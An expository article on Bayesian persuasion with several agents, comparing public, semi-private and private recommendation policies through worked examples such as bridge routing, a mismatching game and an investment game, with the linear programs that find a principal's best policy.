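# Public and Private Recommendations in Bayesian Persuasion with Several Agents

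## One informed principal, several agents, and who hears which recommendation

Bayesian persuasion is the branch of game theory that studies influence through information alone. A *principal* can find out a fact that matters to other people, the *agents*, and wants them to act in a certain way. It cannot pay them, punish them or give them orders, so it controls only what they learn. The agents know that the principal has an interest in their choices. They update their beliefs using Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence) and then do what is best for themselves. Much of the literature calls the principal the "sender" or "information designer" and the agents "receivers" or "players".

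A principal with several agents can announce all its recommendations to everybody or give each agent only its own. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) uses the navigation app Waze as an example, which shows why this choice might matter. If the app sends every user in a district to the same lightly loaded road, the road fills up and is no longer a good choice. The app therefore has to spread its users out. But drivers are free to ignore it, so each recommendation must also suit the driver who gets it.

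### The single judge and the gap that remained

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011; working paper 2009) gave the subject its name and its standard example. A prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth tries to persuade a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start out thinking that the defendant is guilty with probability 30 percent, so without further evidence the judge acquits. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can do better with a less precise investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and enough of the innocent that an incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The judge then convicts 60 percent of the time, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

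The prosecutor must report the result truthfully and in full, so he can influence the outcome only by choosing the tests beforehand. This commitment assumption is strong. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases where something outside the model holds the principal to its rule: US law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, drug companies must submit trial designs before they gather data, and schools fix a grading scheme before they grade. Where nothing of the kind exists, the model still gives an upper bound on the principal's gain, since they prove that no other form of communication can bring a larger one.

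Kamenica and Gentzkow's article is about one receiver, with a short passage on several near the end. If each receiver cares only about her own action, and the sender's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each receiver, the sender can treat the problem as many separate one-receiver problems. Their method also works if the sender can speak only in public, because all receivers end up with the same belief and one can ask what the group will do at that belief. They left open the case where the sender can send private messages and receivers care about each other's actions. Their method tracks only beliefs about the state, which is not enough in this case. For example, a bidder in an auction may have a fixed opinion of what the object is worth and still bid differently depending on whether she thinks her rivals are well informed.

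### The order of moves

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) sets out the general model for any number of agents.

1. Principal and agents share a *prior*: they attach the same probabilities to the possible *states*, a state being the unknown fact that affects payoffs.
2. The principal commits to a *policy*, a publicly known rule that gives, for each state, a probability distribution over messages.
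3. Chance draws the state.
4. The principal observes the state and sends the messages that its policy generates.
5. Each agent chooses an action.
6. Everyone receives a payoff, which may depend on the state and on all the actions together.

Most of the model's force comes from having the principal commit to a rule before observing the state. In cheap talk models, the informed party sees the state first and then picks a convenient message, so the listener has to guess at motives. Here the agents know the rule, which fixes what each message means. As Bergemann and Morris point out, the principal does not strictly need to know the state either. A doctor who orders a diagnostic test may know as little as the patient, as long as the result depends on the patient's condition.

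The common prior is also a substantive assumption. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes it as the view that people's probability estimates differ only because their information and experience differ. In the basic model, the agents have no information beyond the prior. When they do, the principal has less influence over them. It cannot influence a single agent who already knows the state, but it may still influence several such agents by using private recommendations to coordinate their actions.

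The principal may be benevolent. The navigation app, for example, may well want to minimise total travel time. A principal that shared a single agent's interests would disclose everything to it. With several agents, even a benevolent principal may prefer to withhold some information, because fully informed agents still pursue their own interests and can reach an outcome that is bad for all of them, such as every driver taking the fast road. A hostile principal can also do more harm when there are several agents. A single agent can always take the action that looked best at the outset, so persuasion cannot leave it worse off on average. Mansour and colleagues note that this protection disappears in a group, where a principal can push the agents' combined payoff below that of the worst equilibrium they would have reached without the principal.

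### Who sees what

Suppose that a town has a bridge and a ring road, and that on some mornings roadworks block half the bridge. Only the app knows about the roadworks. Its message contains a list of who should take which route and possibly further information about the bridge, which may differ from driver to driver. *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) classifies policies by how much of this message each agent sees.

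Under a *public policy*, every agent sees everything the principal sends. Ana learns that she should take the bridge, that Ben and Carla should take the ring road, and whatever the app has told anyone about the roadworks. Under a *private policy*, Ana's phone shows only her own route and her own note. She has to work out what the recommendation "bridge" implies about the roadworks and about how many other drivers got the same advice. Under a *semi-private policy*, the app publishes the list of routes but sends each driver's note privately. Shaki and colleagues introduced this case for settings where agents can see or know what the others will do, but the principal can still communicate privately with each of them.

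| Policy | Own route | Other drivers' routes | Notes sent to other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | seen | seen | seen |
| Semi-private | seen | seen | hidden |
| Private | seen | hidden | hidden |

In all three cases, the agents know the policy, which is the rule that generates the messages. A private policy keeps only the particular messages secret. Ana may know that on a bad morning the app sends one driver in three over the bridge, but she doesn't know whether this is a bad morning or who the other drivers on the bridge will be.

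### When one agent's choice matters to another

An *externality* is an effect of one agent's action on another agent's payoff. If someone plants a front garden, the neighbours enjoy looking at it whether or not they garden themselves. This externality makes the neighbours better off without changing what they want to do. Cases are harder when one agent's action also changes which action is best for another.

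Actions are *strategic complements* when an action becomes more attractive to one agent as others take it. For example, leaving money in a shaky bank is reasonable as long as the other depositors leave theirs, but foolish once they start withdrawing. Actions are *strategic substitutes* when an action becomes less attractive as others take it. In the bridge example, each additional car on the bridge makes the ring road a better choice.

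Bergemann and Morris study a small game in which two firms decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good. Each firm gets an extra payoff when both invest. The investments are complements if this extra payoff is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Bergemann and Morris then add a spillover, a fixed benefit to each firm whenever the other invests. The spillover doesn't change either firm's best choice, since neither controls what the other does. But it can change what a benevolent government would want to recommend, because each firm ignores the benefit its investment gives the other.

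Externalities can also come from a voting rule. Shaki and colleagues describe a company that designs a clinical trial to win over a drug regulator's committee. The committee decides by majority, so the effect of a member's vote on her reputation depends on how the others vote.

### Obedience and the kinds of equilibrium

A recommendation helps the principal only if the agent follows it. *Obedience* is the condition that each agent does best by following its recommendation, given what it learns from the recommendation and assuming that the other agents follow theirs. The condition must hold for every recommendation an agent might receive. For example, it fails if a driver would be better off on the bridge on the mornings when the app sends her to the ring road, even if she gains from trusting the app over a whole year.

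The conditions for obedience depend on how much the agents see, and three equilibrium concepts cover the different cases. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing her own while the others keep theirs. When a public policy announces the full list of actions, each agent knows what all the others are about to do, so the list must be a Nash equilibrium of the game given the agents' beliefs after the announcement.

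Private recommendations allow more outcomes than public ones. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a chance device picks a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player her own part, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, trace the idea to a 1974 article by Robert Aumann, from which they borrow their title. Aumann was mainly interested there in players who base their choices on events whose odds they disagree about, such as horse races. Robert Rosenthal first used the name "correlated equilibrium" in the same year.

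Aumann illustrates the concept with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. A mediator chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: both swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves. The mediator then tells each driver only what she herself should do. A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other has heard "swerve", so she drives on. A driver who hears "swerve" doesn't know what the other was told, and the risk of a crash is enough to make her comply. Each driver gets 5 on average.

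If the mediator had announced both recommendations to both drivers, the scheme would have failed. On hearing that both were to swerve, each driver would have driven on to get 7 instead of 6. No lottery over the Nash equilibria of this game gives both drivers an expected payoff of 5. The example has no hidden state, so the gain comes entirely from each driver's uncertainty about the other.

A *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, a term introduced by Bergemann and Morris (2016) in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, adds the hidden state to correlated equilibrium. It is a rule that assigns a list of actions to each state, possibly at random, and satisfies obedience when each agent sees only its own action. Such a rule can make behaviour depend on facts that no agent knows. For example, the app may send fewer drivers over the bridge on bad mornings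 without telling anybody that the morning is bad. Bergemann and Morris (2016) use the concept to organise the field in a shorter survey, *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*. When there are many agents and the principal knows no more than they do, the problem is coordination, as in chicken. An informed principal with one agent faces a problem of persuasion, like the prosecutor with the judge. The app faces both problems because it is informed and has many drivers to direct.

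The set of Bayes correlated equilibria contains every outcome that information could bring about, and the principal picks the one it prefers. Because the set does not depend on what the principal wants, an analyst can also use it where there is no principal, to find out what might happen in a market or a bank run when nobody knows how much the participants know.

### Why recommendations are enough

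A principal could send many kinds of messages, such as traffic maps or accident reports, but the *revelation principle* lets us consider only recommended actions, because any message can be relabelled as the action it induces. Suppose that Ana takes the ring road whenever the app reports an accident on the bridge, and also whenever it reports fog. The app can replace both reports with "take the ring road". Ana now knows less, but since the ring road was her best choice after either report, it is still her best choice when she cannot tell which report she would have received. Every driver behaves as before, in every state. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for one receiver. The argument is older for correlated equilibrium; Forges and Ray recount that two authors writing in 1978 already called it known and easy to check.

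Public policies allow the same relabelling, with the full list of actions as the label, so long as each agent takes a definite action after each announcement. (If the agents were privately tossing coins, publishing the results would tell them too much.)

By the same reasoning, the principal can always do at least as well with a private policy as with a public one. Given any public policy that the agents obey, the principal can instead tell each agent only its own recommendation. The recommended action was the agent's best choice after every list that recommended it to that agent, so it remains the best choice when the agent can't see the rest of the list. Bergemann and Morris make the general point, in terms of constraints, that anything an agent learns beyond what it needs for its choice gives it more opportunities to disobey.

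These conclusions rest on several assumptions, and real settings often break them.

- *Agents deviate one at a time.* Obedience compares following the recommendation with disobeying it alone. Shaki and colleagues show that the ordinary revelation principle fails when groups of agents can deviate jointly.
- *The principal picks the equilibrium.* The same messages may support several patterns of behaviour, and the model lets the principal count on the one it likes best. With one agent this only means that ties go the principal's way. With several, the agents may settle on a quite different equilibrium, and bare recommendations may then no longer be enough.
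- *Every information structure is available.* The principal can make its messages as precise or as vague as it likes, correlate them across agents in any way, and keep private messages private. Drivers who compare phones at the petrol station break this assumption.

Bergemann and Morris add that information costs nothing to use, that there is only one principal, and that the interaction happens once. Repetition matters because a principal who meets the same agents again can use information as a reward, for example by withholding tomorrow's traffic report from a driver who ignored today's advice.

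## What an agent infers from its own recommendation

An agent that receives a private recommendation must use it to form beliefs about the state and about what the other agents will do.

Suppose the town with the bridge has three drivers, Ana, Ben and Carla, and roadworks on half of all mornings. The app sends two randomly chosen drivers over the bridge on clear mornings, and only one on mornings with roadworks. Ana's phone therefore shows "bridge" on two-thirds of clear mornings and one-third of mornings with roadworks. When she sees "bridge", she believes the morning is clear with probability 2/3.

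Three situations fit her message: the morning is clear and Ben is also on the bridge, the morning is clear and Carla is also on the bridge, or there are roadworks and she has the bridge to herself. Each had probability 1/6 before she looked at her phone, so each now has probability 1/3. If the phone had shown "ring road", the three possible situations would have been roadworks with Ben on the bridge, roadworks with Carla on it, or a clear morning with both on it. Each would again have had probability 1/3, so roadworks would have been more likely than a clear morning.

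### The updating formula

An *action vector* is a list saying which agent is to take which action. Shaki and colleagues give the general form of Ana's calculation. Write μ(ω) for the prior probability of state ω, and m for everything that one agent sees. Write σ(m | ω) for the probability that the policy shows this agent m in state ω, and σ(m, a | ω) for the probability that it does so while recommending the action vector a. After seeing m, the agent's belief is

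P(a, ω | m) = μ(ω) · σ(m, a | ω) ÷ Σ μ(ω′) · σ(m | ω′),

where the sum runs over all states ω′. The top line is the probability, before any message, that the state is ω, the vector is a and the agent sees m. The bottom line is the probability that the agent sees m at all. For Ana these are 1/6 and 1/2, which gives 1/3. Any vector that assigns the agent a different action from the one it heard gets probability zero.

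Under a public policy, the message contains the whole vector, so only the state remains uncertain:

P(ω | m) = μ(ω) · σ(m | ω) ÷ Σ μ(ω′) · σ(m | ω′).

Under a public policy, all agents see the same message m and therefore hold the same belief. If Ana's app published its lists, every driver would know whether there were roadworks, because two names on the bridge always mean a clear morning and one name always means roadworks. Under a semi-private policy, two drivers with the same payoffs and the same recommended route can disagree about how likely roadworks are, because their notes may differ.

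*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that when there are externalities, a receiver's action can depend on her beliefs about the other receivers' beliefs, on her beliefs about their beliefs about hers, and so on. Direct recommendations make this regress unnecessary. If Ana assumes that Ben obeys, she can predict his route from his recommendation without knowing what he thinks about the roadworks. To compare her options, she needs only a joint belief about the state and the action vector. This fits Aumann's approach, in which players treat uncertainty about what others will do like any other uncertainty.

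Without externalities, each agent needs to infer less from her recommendation. In *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021), each receiver's payoff depends only on the state and her own action, so she updates her belief about the state and does not need to infer the other receivers' private recommendations.

### What happens to the belief if the agent disobeys

Bergemann and Morris stress that an agent uses the same belief to evaluate obeying and disobeying its recommendation. The agent has already heard the recommendation, and ignoring it doesn't change what the agent learned from it. Disobeying also doesn't change what the other agents do, since they act on their own messages without seeing the deviation.

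Both sides of the comparison have the same denominator, the probability of receiving the message, so one can multiply it away. Each side is then a sum of payoffs, each weighted by the prior probability of a state times the probability that the policy recommends a particular vector in that state. These sums are linear in the policy's probabilities, so a computer can find the best policy by linear programming.

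The same cancellation works when everyone knows the state. *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026) studies a system that two agents control jointly over several periods. Everyone sees the current state and the full history, so a recommendation can only inform an agent about the other agent's current recommendation. The agent's belief also accounts for random shocks to the system, which are independent of the messages. To form this belief, the agent divides the probability of the pair of messages by the probability of its own message, and the divisor again drops out of the obedience condition. Sun and Nayyar also point out that for a message the policy never sends, both sides of the condition are zero. The condition then holds automatically, so there is no need to specify what an agent would believe after receiving that message.

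### The mismatching game

Shaki and colleagues use a small game to isolate what an agent can learn about the other agents. The game has only one state, so there is nothing to learn about the world. Two agents each choose a1 or a2. Each gets 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. The principal gets 1 if both choose a1 and 0 otherwise, so it wants an outcome that both agents would like to avoid.

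Their policy recommends (a1, a2) with probability 3/8, (a2, a1) with probability 3/8 and (a1, a1) with probability 2/8. Consider the first agent.

- If it hears a2, the vector must be (a2, a1). The other agent will play a1, so obeying gives the first agent 1 for certain.
- If it hears a1, which happens with probability 5/8, the vector is either (a1, a2) or (a1, a1). The probability that the other agent plays a2 is 3/8 ÷ 5/8 = 3/5. Obeying therefore gives an expected payoff of 3/5, and switching to a2 gives 2/5.

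The second agent is in the same position, so both obey. The principal gets its preferred outcome a quarter of the time, even though neither agent would knowingly go along with it.

The principal can do better. Suppose it recommends (a1, a2) with probability p, (a2, a1) with probability q and (a1, a1) with probability r. When told to play a1, the first agent obeys as long as the second is at least as likely to play a2 as a1, which means p ≥ r. The same condition for the second agent is q ≥ r. Since the three probabilities sum to at most 1, r cannot exceed 1/3. The principal reaches this limit by recommending each of the three vectors with probability 1/3.

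An agent that hears a1 under this policy thinks the other agent is equally likely to play either action. It is therefore indifferent, and obeys only under the model's convention of breaking ties in the principal's favour. The principal can do almost as well without this convention. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, an agent that hears a1 thinks there is about a 51.5 percent chance that the other will play a2, so it strictly prefers to obey, and the principal gets 0.32.

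If the principal instead announces (a1, a1) publicly, each agent expects the other to play a1 and so switches to a2. The agents will follow a public recommendation only if it is (a1, a2) or (a2, a1), and both give the principal 0.

Agents may also randomise. In the game's third Nash equilibrium, each agent independently plays a1 with probability 1/2. Each is then indifferent between its actions, because the other is equally likely to match or mismatch it. The probability that both play a1 is 1/4, so the principal gets 1/4 without sending any message. No public message can improve on this, because after any announcement the agents still play one of the three Nash equilibria, which are worth 0, 0 and 1/4 to the principal.

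| Arrangement | Principal's expected payoff | Each agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Principal announces (a1, a2) or (a2, a1), each half the time | 0 | 1 |
| Agents randomise independently | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Private policy with 3/8, 3/8, 2/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Private policy with 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Shaki and colleagues conclude in a footnote that private persuasion can do strictly better than public and semi-private persuasion. In their model, a public policy recommends definite actions, so their policy's 1/4 should be compared with 0 and is a strict gain. If agents may randomise, however, their policy only equals what the principal would get by staying silent. A strict gain then requires a policy such as the one with 1/3 on each vector. They did not need to find the best policy, because they built the example to show that the principal has to use both (a1, a2) and (a2, a1), even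 though the number of agents playing each action is the same in both.

The private policy does better than independent randomisation for both the principal and the agents because it never recommends the vector (a2, a2), which is worth nothing to any of them. When the agents toss their own coins, they play (a2, a2) a quarter of the time. Avoiding it leaves more probability for the outcome that the principal wants and for the outcomes that keep the agents obedient.

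### Why the belief must be joint

In the mismatching game, an agent only has to think about what the other agent will do. When the state is also uncertain, the agent has to work out how likely each combination of state and other agent's action is. Considering the state and the action separately can give the wrong answer, even if the probabilities for each are correct.

Suppose the state is equally likely to be good or bad. In the good state, the principal tells both agents to act. In the bad state, it tosses a coin to pick one agent, tells that agent to act and tells the other to wait. An agent that acts gets +1 if the state is good and the other agent also acts, and −1 otherwise. An agent that waits gets 0.

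An agent always hears "act" in the good state and hears it half the time in the bad state. After hearing it, the agent believes that the state is good with probability 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. In that case, the other agent acts exactly when the state is good. Acting therefore gives a payoff of +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3. The expected payoff is 1/3, so the agent obeys. An agent that hears "wait" knows that the state is bad, so it obeys too.

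Multiplying the separate beliefs would give a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that the state is good and the other agent acts. The expected payoff from acting would then be 4/9 − 5/9 = −1/9, which wrongly implies that the agent will refuse.

| Combination, after hearing "act" | Correct probability | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Good state, other acts | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Good state, other waits | 0 | 2/9 |
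| Bad state, other acts | 0 | 2/9 |
| Bad state, other waits | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The product puts a combined probability of 4/9 on two situations that the policy never produces. (The example is only about inference. A principal that simply wanted as much acting as possible could tell both agents to act in both states, which would leave them indifferent.)

People seem to make a version of this mistake. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models players who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder overpays because she fails to see that the others bid low for a reason. In one example, a used car has a fixed price of $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and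 $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and will sell only a lemon at that price, so a rational buyer refuses. A buyer who ignores how the seller's decision depends on the car's quality thinks that a car on offer is still good half the time, values it at $1,500 and buys a lemon.

Eyster and Rabin measure the mistake with a number χ between 0 and 1. At χ = 0 the agent reasons correctly, and at χ = 1 she ignores the connection completely, which amounts to multiplying the separate beliefs. In the example with two states, such an agent thinks the expected payoff from acting is 1/3 − 4χ/9, so she refuses to act only if χ is above 3/4. When Eyster and Rabin compared their model with data from experiments on trade, auctions, voting and disclosure, every value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than fully rational play, with one exception. An agent in that range would still obey here,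 though she would expect to gain less from it. None of those experiments tested private recommendations from a principal, so this is at most a hint about how people would respond to them.

Eyster and Rabin prove that the mistake makes no difference in games where no player's payoff depends on what the other players know. The mismatching game is one of these, because it has no hidden fact for an action to depend on.

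It also does no harm when the state and the other agent's action affect the payoff separately, as in the investment game of Bergemann and Morris. Suppose that good and bad conditions are equally likely, and that investing earns a firm 0.4 in good conditions and loses it 1 in bad conditions. In either case, the firm's payoff is 0.1 lower if the other firm also invests. A government that wants as much investment as possible can tell both firms to invest when conditions are good. When conditions are bad, it tells only the first firm to invest with probability 0.3, only the second with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.4.

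A firm that hears "invest" believes conditions are good with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.65, or 10/13. Given that recommendation, its rival invests exactly when conditions are good, so also with probability 10/13. The firm's expected payoff from investing is 10/13 × 0.3 − 3/13 = 0, so it is just willing to obey. Treating the two beliefs as independent gives the same answer, because the rival's investment lowers the firm's payoff by 0.1 whatever the conditions. The example with the two states is different because the other agent's action helps there only if the state is good.

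### A checklist of inference errors

Each of these mistakes leaves a trace in the calculation.

- *Ignoring one's own message.* The belief comes out the same whatever the agent hears. Under the policy with 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, each agent plays a1 with probability 5/8 overall. An agent that hears a1 and uses this figure for the other will wrongly switch to a2, when the correct figure is 2/5.
- *Treating a private message as public.* The analyst asks whether both agents would accept (a1, a1) if they saw it, finds that they would not, and rules it out. Only Nash equilibria then survive, and secrecy never seems to help.
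- *Changing the belief along with the action.* An agent that hears a1 considers playing a2 and borrows the belief that goes with hearing a2. It then expects 1 from disobeying, although the correct figure is 2/5.
- *Averaging over messages.* Suppose that the principal raises the probability of (a1, a1) to 0.4 and gives the two mismatched vectors 0.3 each. Agents who obeyed would get 0.6 on average, more than the 1/2 they get by randomising independently, so the policy looks acceptable. But an agent that hears a1 puts 4/7 on the other also playing a1, and it switches. The warning sign is that the principal's supposed payoff of 0.4 is above the maximum of 1/3.
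- *Multiplying separate beliefs.* The calculation gives positive probability to combinations that the policy never produces, such as a good state in which the other agent waits. The same error can arise when a voter considers what it would mean for her vote to be decisive.

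## Computing the best public policy and the best private policy

A linear program finds a principal's best policy by maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to inequalities on weighted sums of those unknowns. The programs for public and private policies have the same unknowns and objective, and differ only in their obedience inequalities.

### The two linear programs

The unknowns are the probabilities σ(a | ω) with which the principal recommends the action vector a in state ω. As before, μ(ω) is the prior. The principal's payoff when the agents play a in state ω is v(a, ω). For each agent i and each alternative action b, gᵢ(a, b, ω) is the agent's gain from obeying in state ω, which is its payoff when everyone plays a minus its payoff when it alone switches to b. Both v and g are known because they come from the payoffs of the game.

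In both programs the principal maximises its expected payoff,

Σ μ(ω) · σ(a | ω) · v(a, ω),

where the sum runs over all states ω and all vectors a. The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1 in each state.

A private policy must satisfy one inequality for every agent i, every action r that the agent might hear, and every alternative b:

Σ μ(ω) · σ(a | ω) · gᵢ(a, b, ω) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states and over all vectors a that give agent i the action r. The policies that pass this test are the Bayes correlated equilibria.

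A public policy that recommends definite actions must satisfy the same inequality for every agent i, every full vector a, and every alternative b to the agent's action in a. The sum is over the states only, because the agents see the full vector.

With ten drivers and two routes, there are 1,024 vectors. The private program has 20 obedience inequalities, two for each driver, and the public program has 10,240.

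If we group the terms of Ana's private inequality for hearing "bridge" by list, each group is the left-hand side of her public inequality for seeing that list. The private inequality is therefore the sum of her public inequalities for all the lists that send her over the bridge. If every public inequality holds, so does their sum, which is another way to see that the best private policy can never do worse than the best public one.

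A private policy can do better than a public one because an agent's gain from obeying at one vector can offset its loss at another, as long as the agent hears the same recommendation in both. In the mismatching game, each agent gets 1 if their actions differ, and the principal wants both to play a1. Under the policy that puts probability 1/3 on each of three vectors, the first agent's inequality for a1 adds +1/3 from (a1, a2) and −1/3 from (a1, a1). The sum is zero, so the agent obeys. The public program requires each term to be non-negative separately, which forces the probability of (a1, a1) down to zero.

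Any other information agents have also splits the inequalities. If a firm has done its own market research, the principal needs a separate inequality for each combination of research result and recommendation. Bergemann and Morris show that this does not always limit what the principal can achieve. In one of their examples, a single firm has a signal that is right 60 percent of the time, and the principal can reach the same set of outcomes as if the firm had no signal, because the signal is too weak to change what the firm would do on its own. Stronger signals shrink the set of outcomes the principal can reach.

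The public program may have no solution. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever action vector the principal announces, one agent wants to switch, so no public recommendation of definite actions is obedient. The private program always has a solution in a game with finitely many agents and actions, because every such game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The principal can draw each agent's action independently from its equilibrium strategy and tell each agent only its own action.

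### Two firms deciding whether to invest

Bergemann and Morris's investment game is small enough to solve by hand. The state is good or bad with equal probability. A firm that stays out gets 0, and a firm that invests gets the following:

| State | Other firm stays out | Other firm invests |
|---|---|---|
| Good | x | x + e |
| Bad | −1 | −1 + e |

The number x lies between 0 and 1, so neither firm would invest without further information when e is small. The government wants as much investment as possible, whatever the state.

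If e is zero, the firms do not affect each other. The government always recommends investing in the good state, and does so with some probability p in the bad state. A firm told to invest does so as long as x − p ≥ 0, so the government sets p = x. With x = 0.4, each firm invests with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the expected number of investments is 1.4. This number is the same whether or not the two firms receive the same recommendation in the bad state.

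Now suppose that e is −0.1, so that each firm would rather invest alone. Because the firms are in identical positions, the government can restrict itself to private policies that treat them alike. If a policy that treats them differently were best, swapping the firms' names would give an equally good policy, and so would averaging the two, because averaging preserves linear inequalities.

Write p_G and p_B for the probability that a given firm hears "invest" in the good and the bad state, and r_G and r_B for the probability that both do. After cancelling the prior, the obedience inequality for "invest" is

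x · p_G − p_B + e · (r_G + r_B) ≥ 0.

The government should still recommend investment to both firms whenever the state is good. Cutting p_G by a small amount would cut r_G by at most twice that amount. For every 0.01 cut, the inequality would lose 0.004 from the first term and recover at most 0.002 from the last, so the government would have to recommend less investment in the bad state too. With p_G and r_G both equal to 1, the inequality becomes

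p_B ≤ 0.3 − 0.1 · r_B.

The government therefore sets r_B to zero, so that the two firms never invest together in the bad state, and sets p_B to 0.3. The firms faced this policy in the earlier example about joint beliefs. A firm that hears "stay out" knows the state is bad, so it obeys as well. The expected number of investments is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3.

Under a public policy, the list "both invest" must satisfy its own inequality. If the government always announces this list in the good state and announces it with probability s in the bad state, each firm will invest only if 0.3 − 1.1s ≥ 0. The largest possible s is 3/11, or about 0.273, so the expected number of investments is 1 + 0.273 = 1.273. The government could also announce lists on which only one firm invests, but each announcement needs enough probability from the good state to be credible, and a list with one investor yields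 less investment for the good-state probability it uses.

The difference comes from how sure a firm must be that the state is good before it will invest. Let q be the probability the firm assigns to the good state and y the probability it assigns to its rival investing. Its expected payoff from investing is 0.4q − (1 − q) − 0.1y, which is zero when q = (1 + 0.1y) ÷ 1.4. Under the public policy, a firm that sees "both invest" knows that its rival will invest, so y is 1 and q must be at least 0.786. Under the private policy, a firm told to invest knows that its rival will invest if the state is good but not if it is bad, so y equals q and the required belief falls to 1 ÷ 1.3, or 0.769.

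| After hearing "invest" | Private policy | Public policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the other firm invests | 0.769 | 1 |
| Belief in the good state needed to invest | 0.769 | 0.786 |
| Overall probability that a given firm invests | 0.65 | 0.636 |
| Expected investments by the two firms | 1.3 | 1.273 |

The third row follows from the second. Each firm always invests in the good state, which has probability 0.5. When a firm invests, the probability that the state is good must equal the required belief, so the firm's overall probability of investing is 0.5 divided by that belief.

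In the private inequality for a firm that hears "invest", the list "both invest" contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.15. The list "only you invest" occurs only in the bad state and contributes 0.5 × 0.3 × (−1) = −0.15, so a firm that could see this list would not invest.

The gain from secrecy is small here, about 2 percent. For x = 0.4 and negative e, the gap between the private and public totals is (0.4 + e) × (−e) ÷ (1 − e). The gap is zero at e = 0, where the firms do not affect each other, and at e = −0.4, where competition is so damaging that the best policy of either kind has both firms invest in the good state and neither in the bad state. Between these values, it peaks at about 0.034 investments, near e = −0.18.

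#### A slip in the published condition

For general x and negative e, the private rule sets p_B = x + e and r_B = 0. In the bad state, each firm then invests alone with probability x + e. These two events cannot overlap, so x + e must be at most 1/2.

In their lecture slides *Static Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) instead assume that x is above 1/2. Their 2019 journal article keeps that assumption and adds that the size of e is at most x − 1/2. Together these conditions make x + e at least 1/2, but it must be at most 1/2 for the "neither invests" entry in their table, 1 − 2x − 2e, to be a probability. With x = 0.7 and e = −0.1, for example, that entry is −0.2.

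The private rule needs a correction when x + e is above 1/2. In the bad state, at least one firm then always invests, and sometimes both do. The inequality gives p_B = x ÷ (1 − 2e). At x = 0.7 and e = −0.1 this is 0.583, and both firms invest in the bad state with probability 0.167. The expected number of investments is 1.583 under the private policy and 1.545 under the best public policy, so Bergemann and Morris's conclusion that private messages are better still holds despite the error.

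The assumption does suit another example in the same article, in which the government wants at least one firm to invest. The government tells both firms to invest when the state is good, and only one, chosen at random, when it is bad. When e is close to zero, a firm told to invest obeys only if x is at least about 1/2.

#### When the firms want to invest together

If e is positive, each firm gains when the other also invests, so joint investment relaxes the obedience inequality. The government therefore makes r_B as large as possible by setting it equal to p_B, which means that in the bad state either both firms invest or neither does. With x = 0.4 and e = 0.1, the inequality becomes 0.5 − 0.9 · p_B ≥ 0. The largest p_B that satisfies it is 0.556, which gives 1.556 expected investments. If the government never had both firms invest in the bad state, as when e was negative, it could reach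 only 1.5.

Under the best rule, each firm can infer the other's recommendation from its own. Publishing the recommendations therefore reveals nothing new, so the public policy is optimal. This relies on the principal choosing the equilibrium, because a firm that hears "invest" believes the state is good with probability 0.643, and at that belief it would stay out if it expected the other firm to stay out.

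### Public policies when agents may randomise

The public program covers only definite recommendations, but after a public message agents may also play a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent randomizes independently. A linear program of this kind cannot handle mixed equilibria directly, because the probability of a vector is then the product of the agents' separate probabilities. *Concavification*, which works with the belief that all agents share after a public message, covers these equilibria too.

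For each common belief p about the state, we list all the Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, of the game the agents would play. Let V(p) be the principal's highest expected payoff among these equilibria. A public policy replaces the prior with one of several possible beliefs, depending on the message. Bayes' rule requires these beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the messages, to average to the prior.

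Conversely, any set of beliefs that averages to the prior is feasible. To induce belief p_m with overall probability λ_m, the principal sends message m in state ω with probability λ_m · p_m(ω) ÷ μ(ω). So the principal can split the prior in any way, and it receives the average of V over the resulting beliefs.

The best such average is the value at the prior of the *concave envelope* of V, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below V. With two states, V can be drawn as a graph over the interval from 0 to 1, and the concave envelope is the shape of a string stretched over the top of it. At any prior where the string is above the graph, the principal gains by sending informative messages. The principal never needs more messages than there are states.

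In the investment game with x = 0.4 and e = −0.1, let p be the common belief that the state is good.

| Common belief p | Equilibrium with the most investment | V(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.714 | Neither firm invests | 0 |
| 0.714 to 0.75 | One firm invests | 1 |
| 0.75 to 0.786 | Each firm invests with probability 14p − 10 | 28p − 20 |
| 0.786 and above | Both firms invest | 2 |

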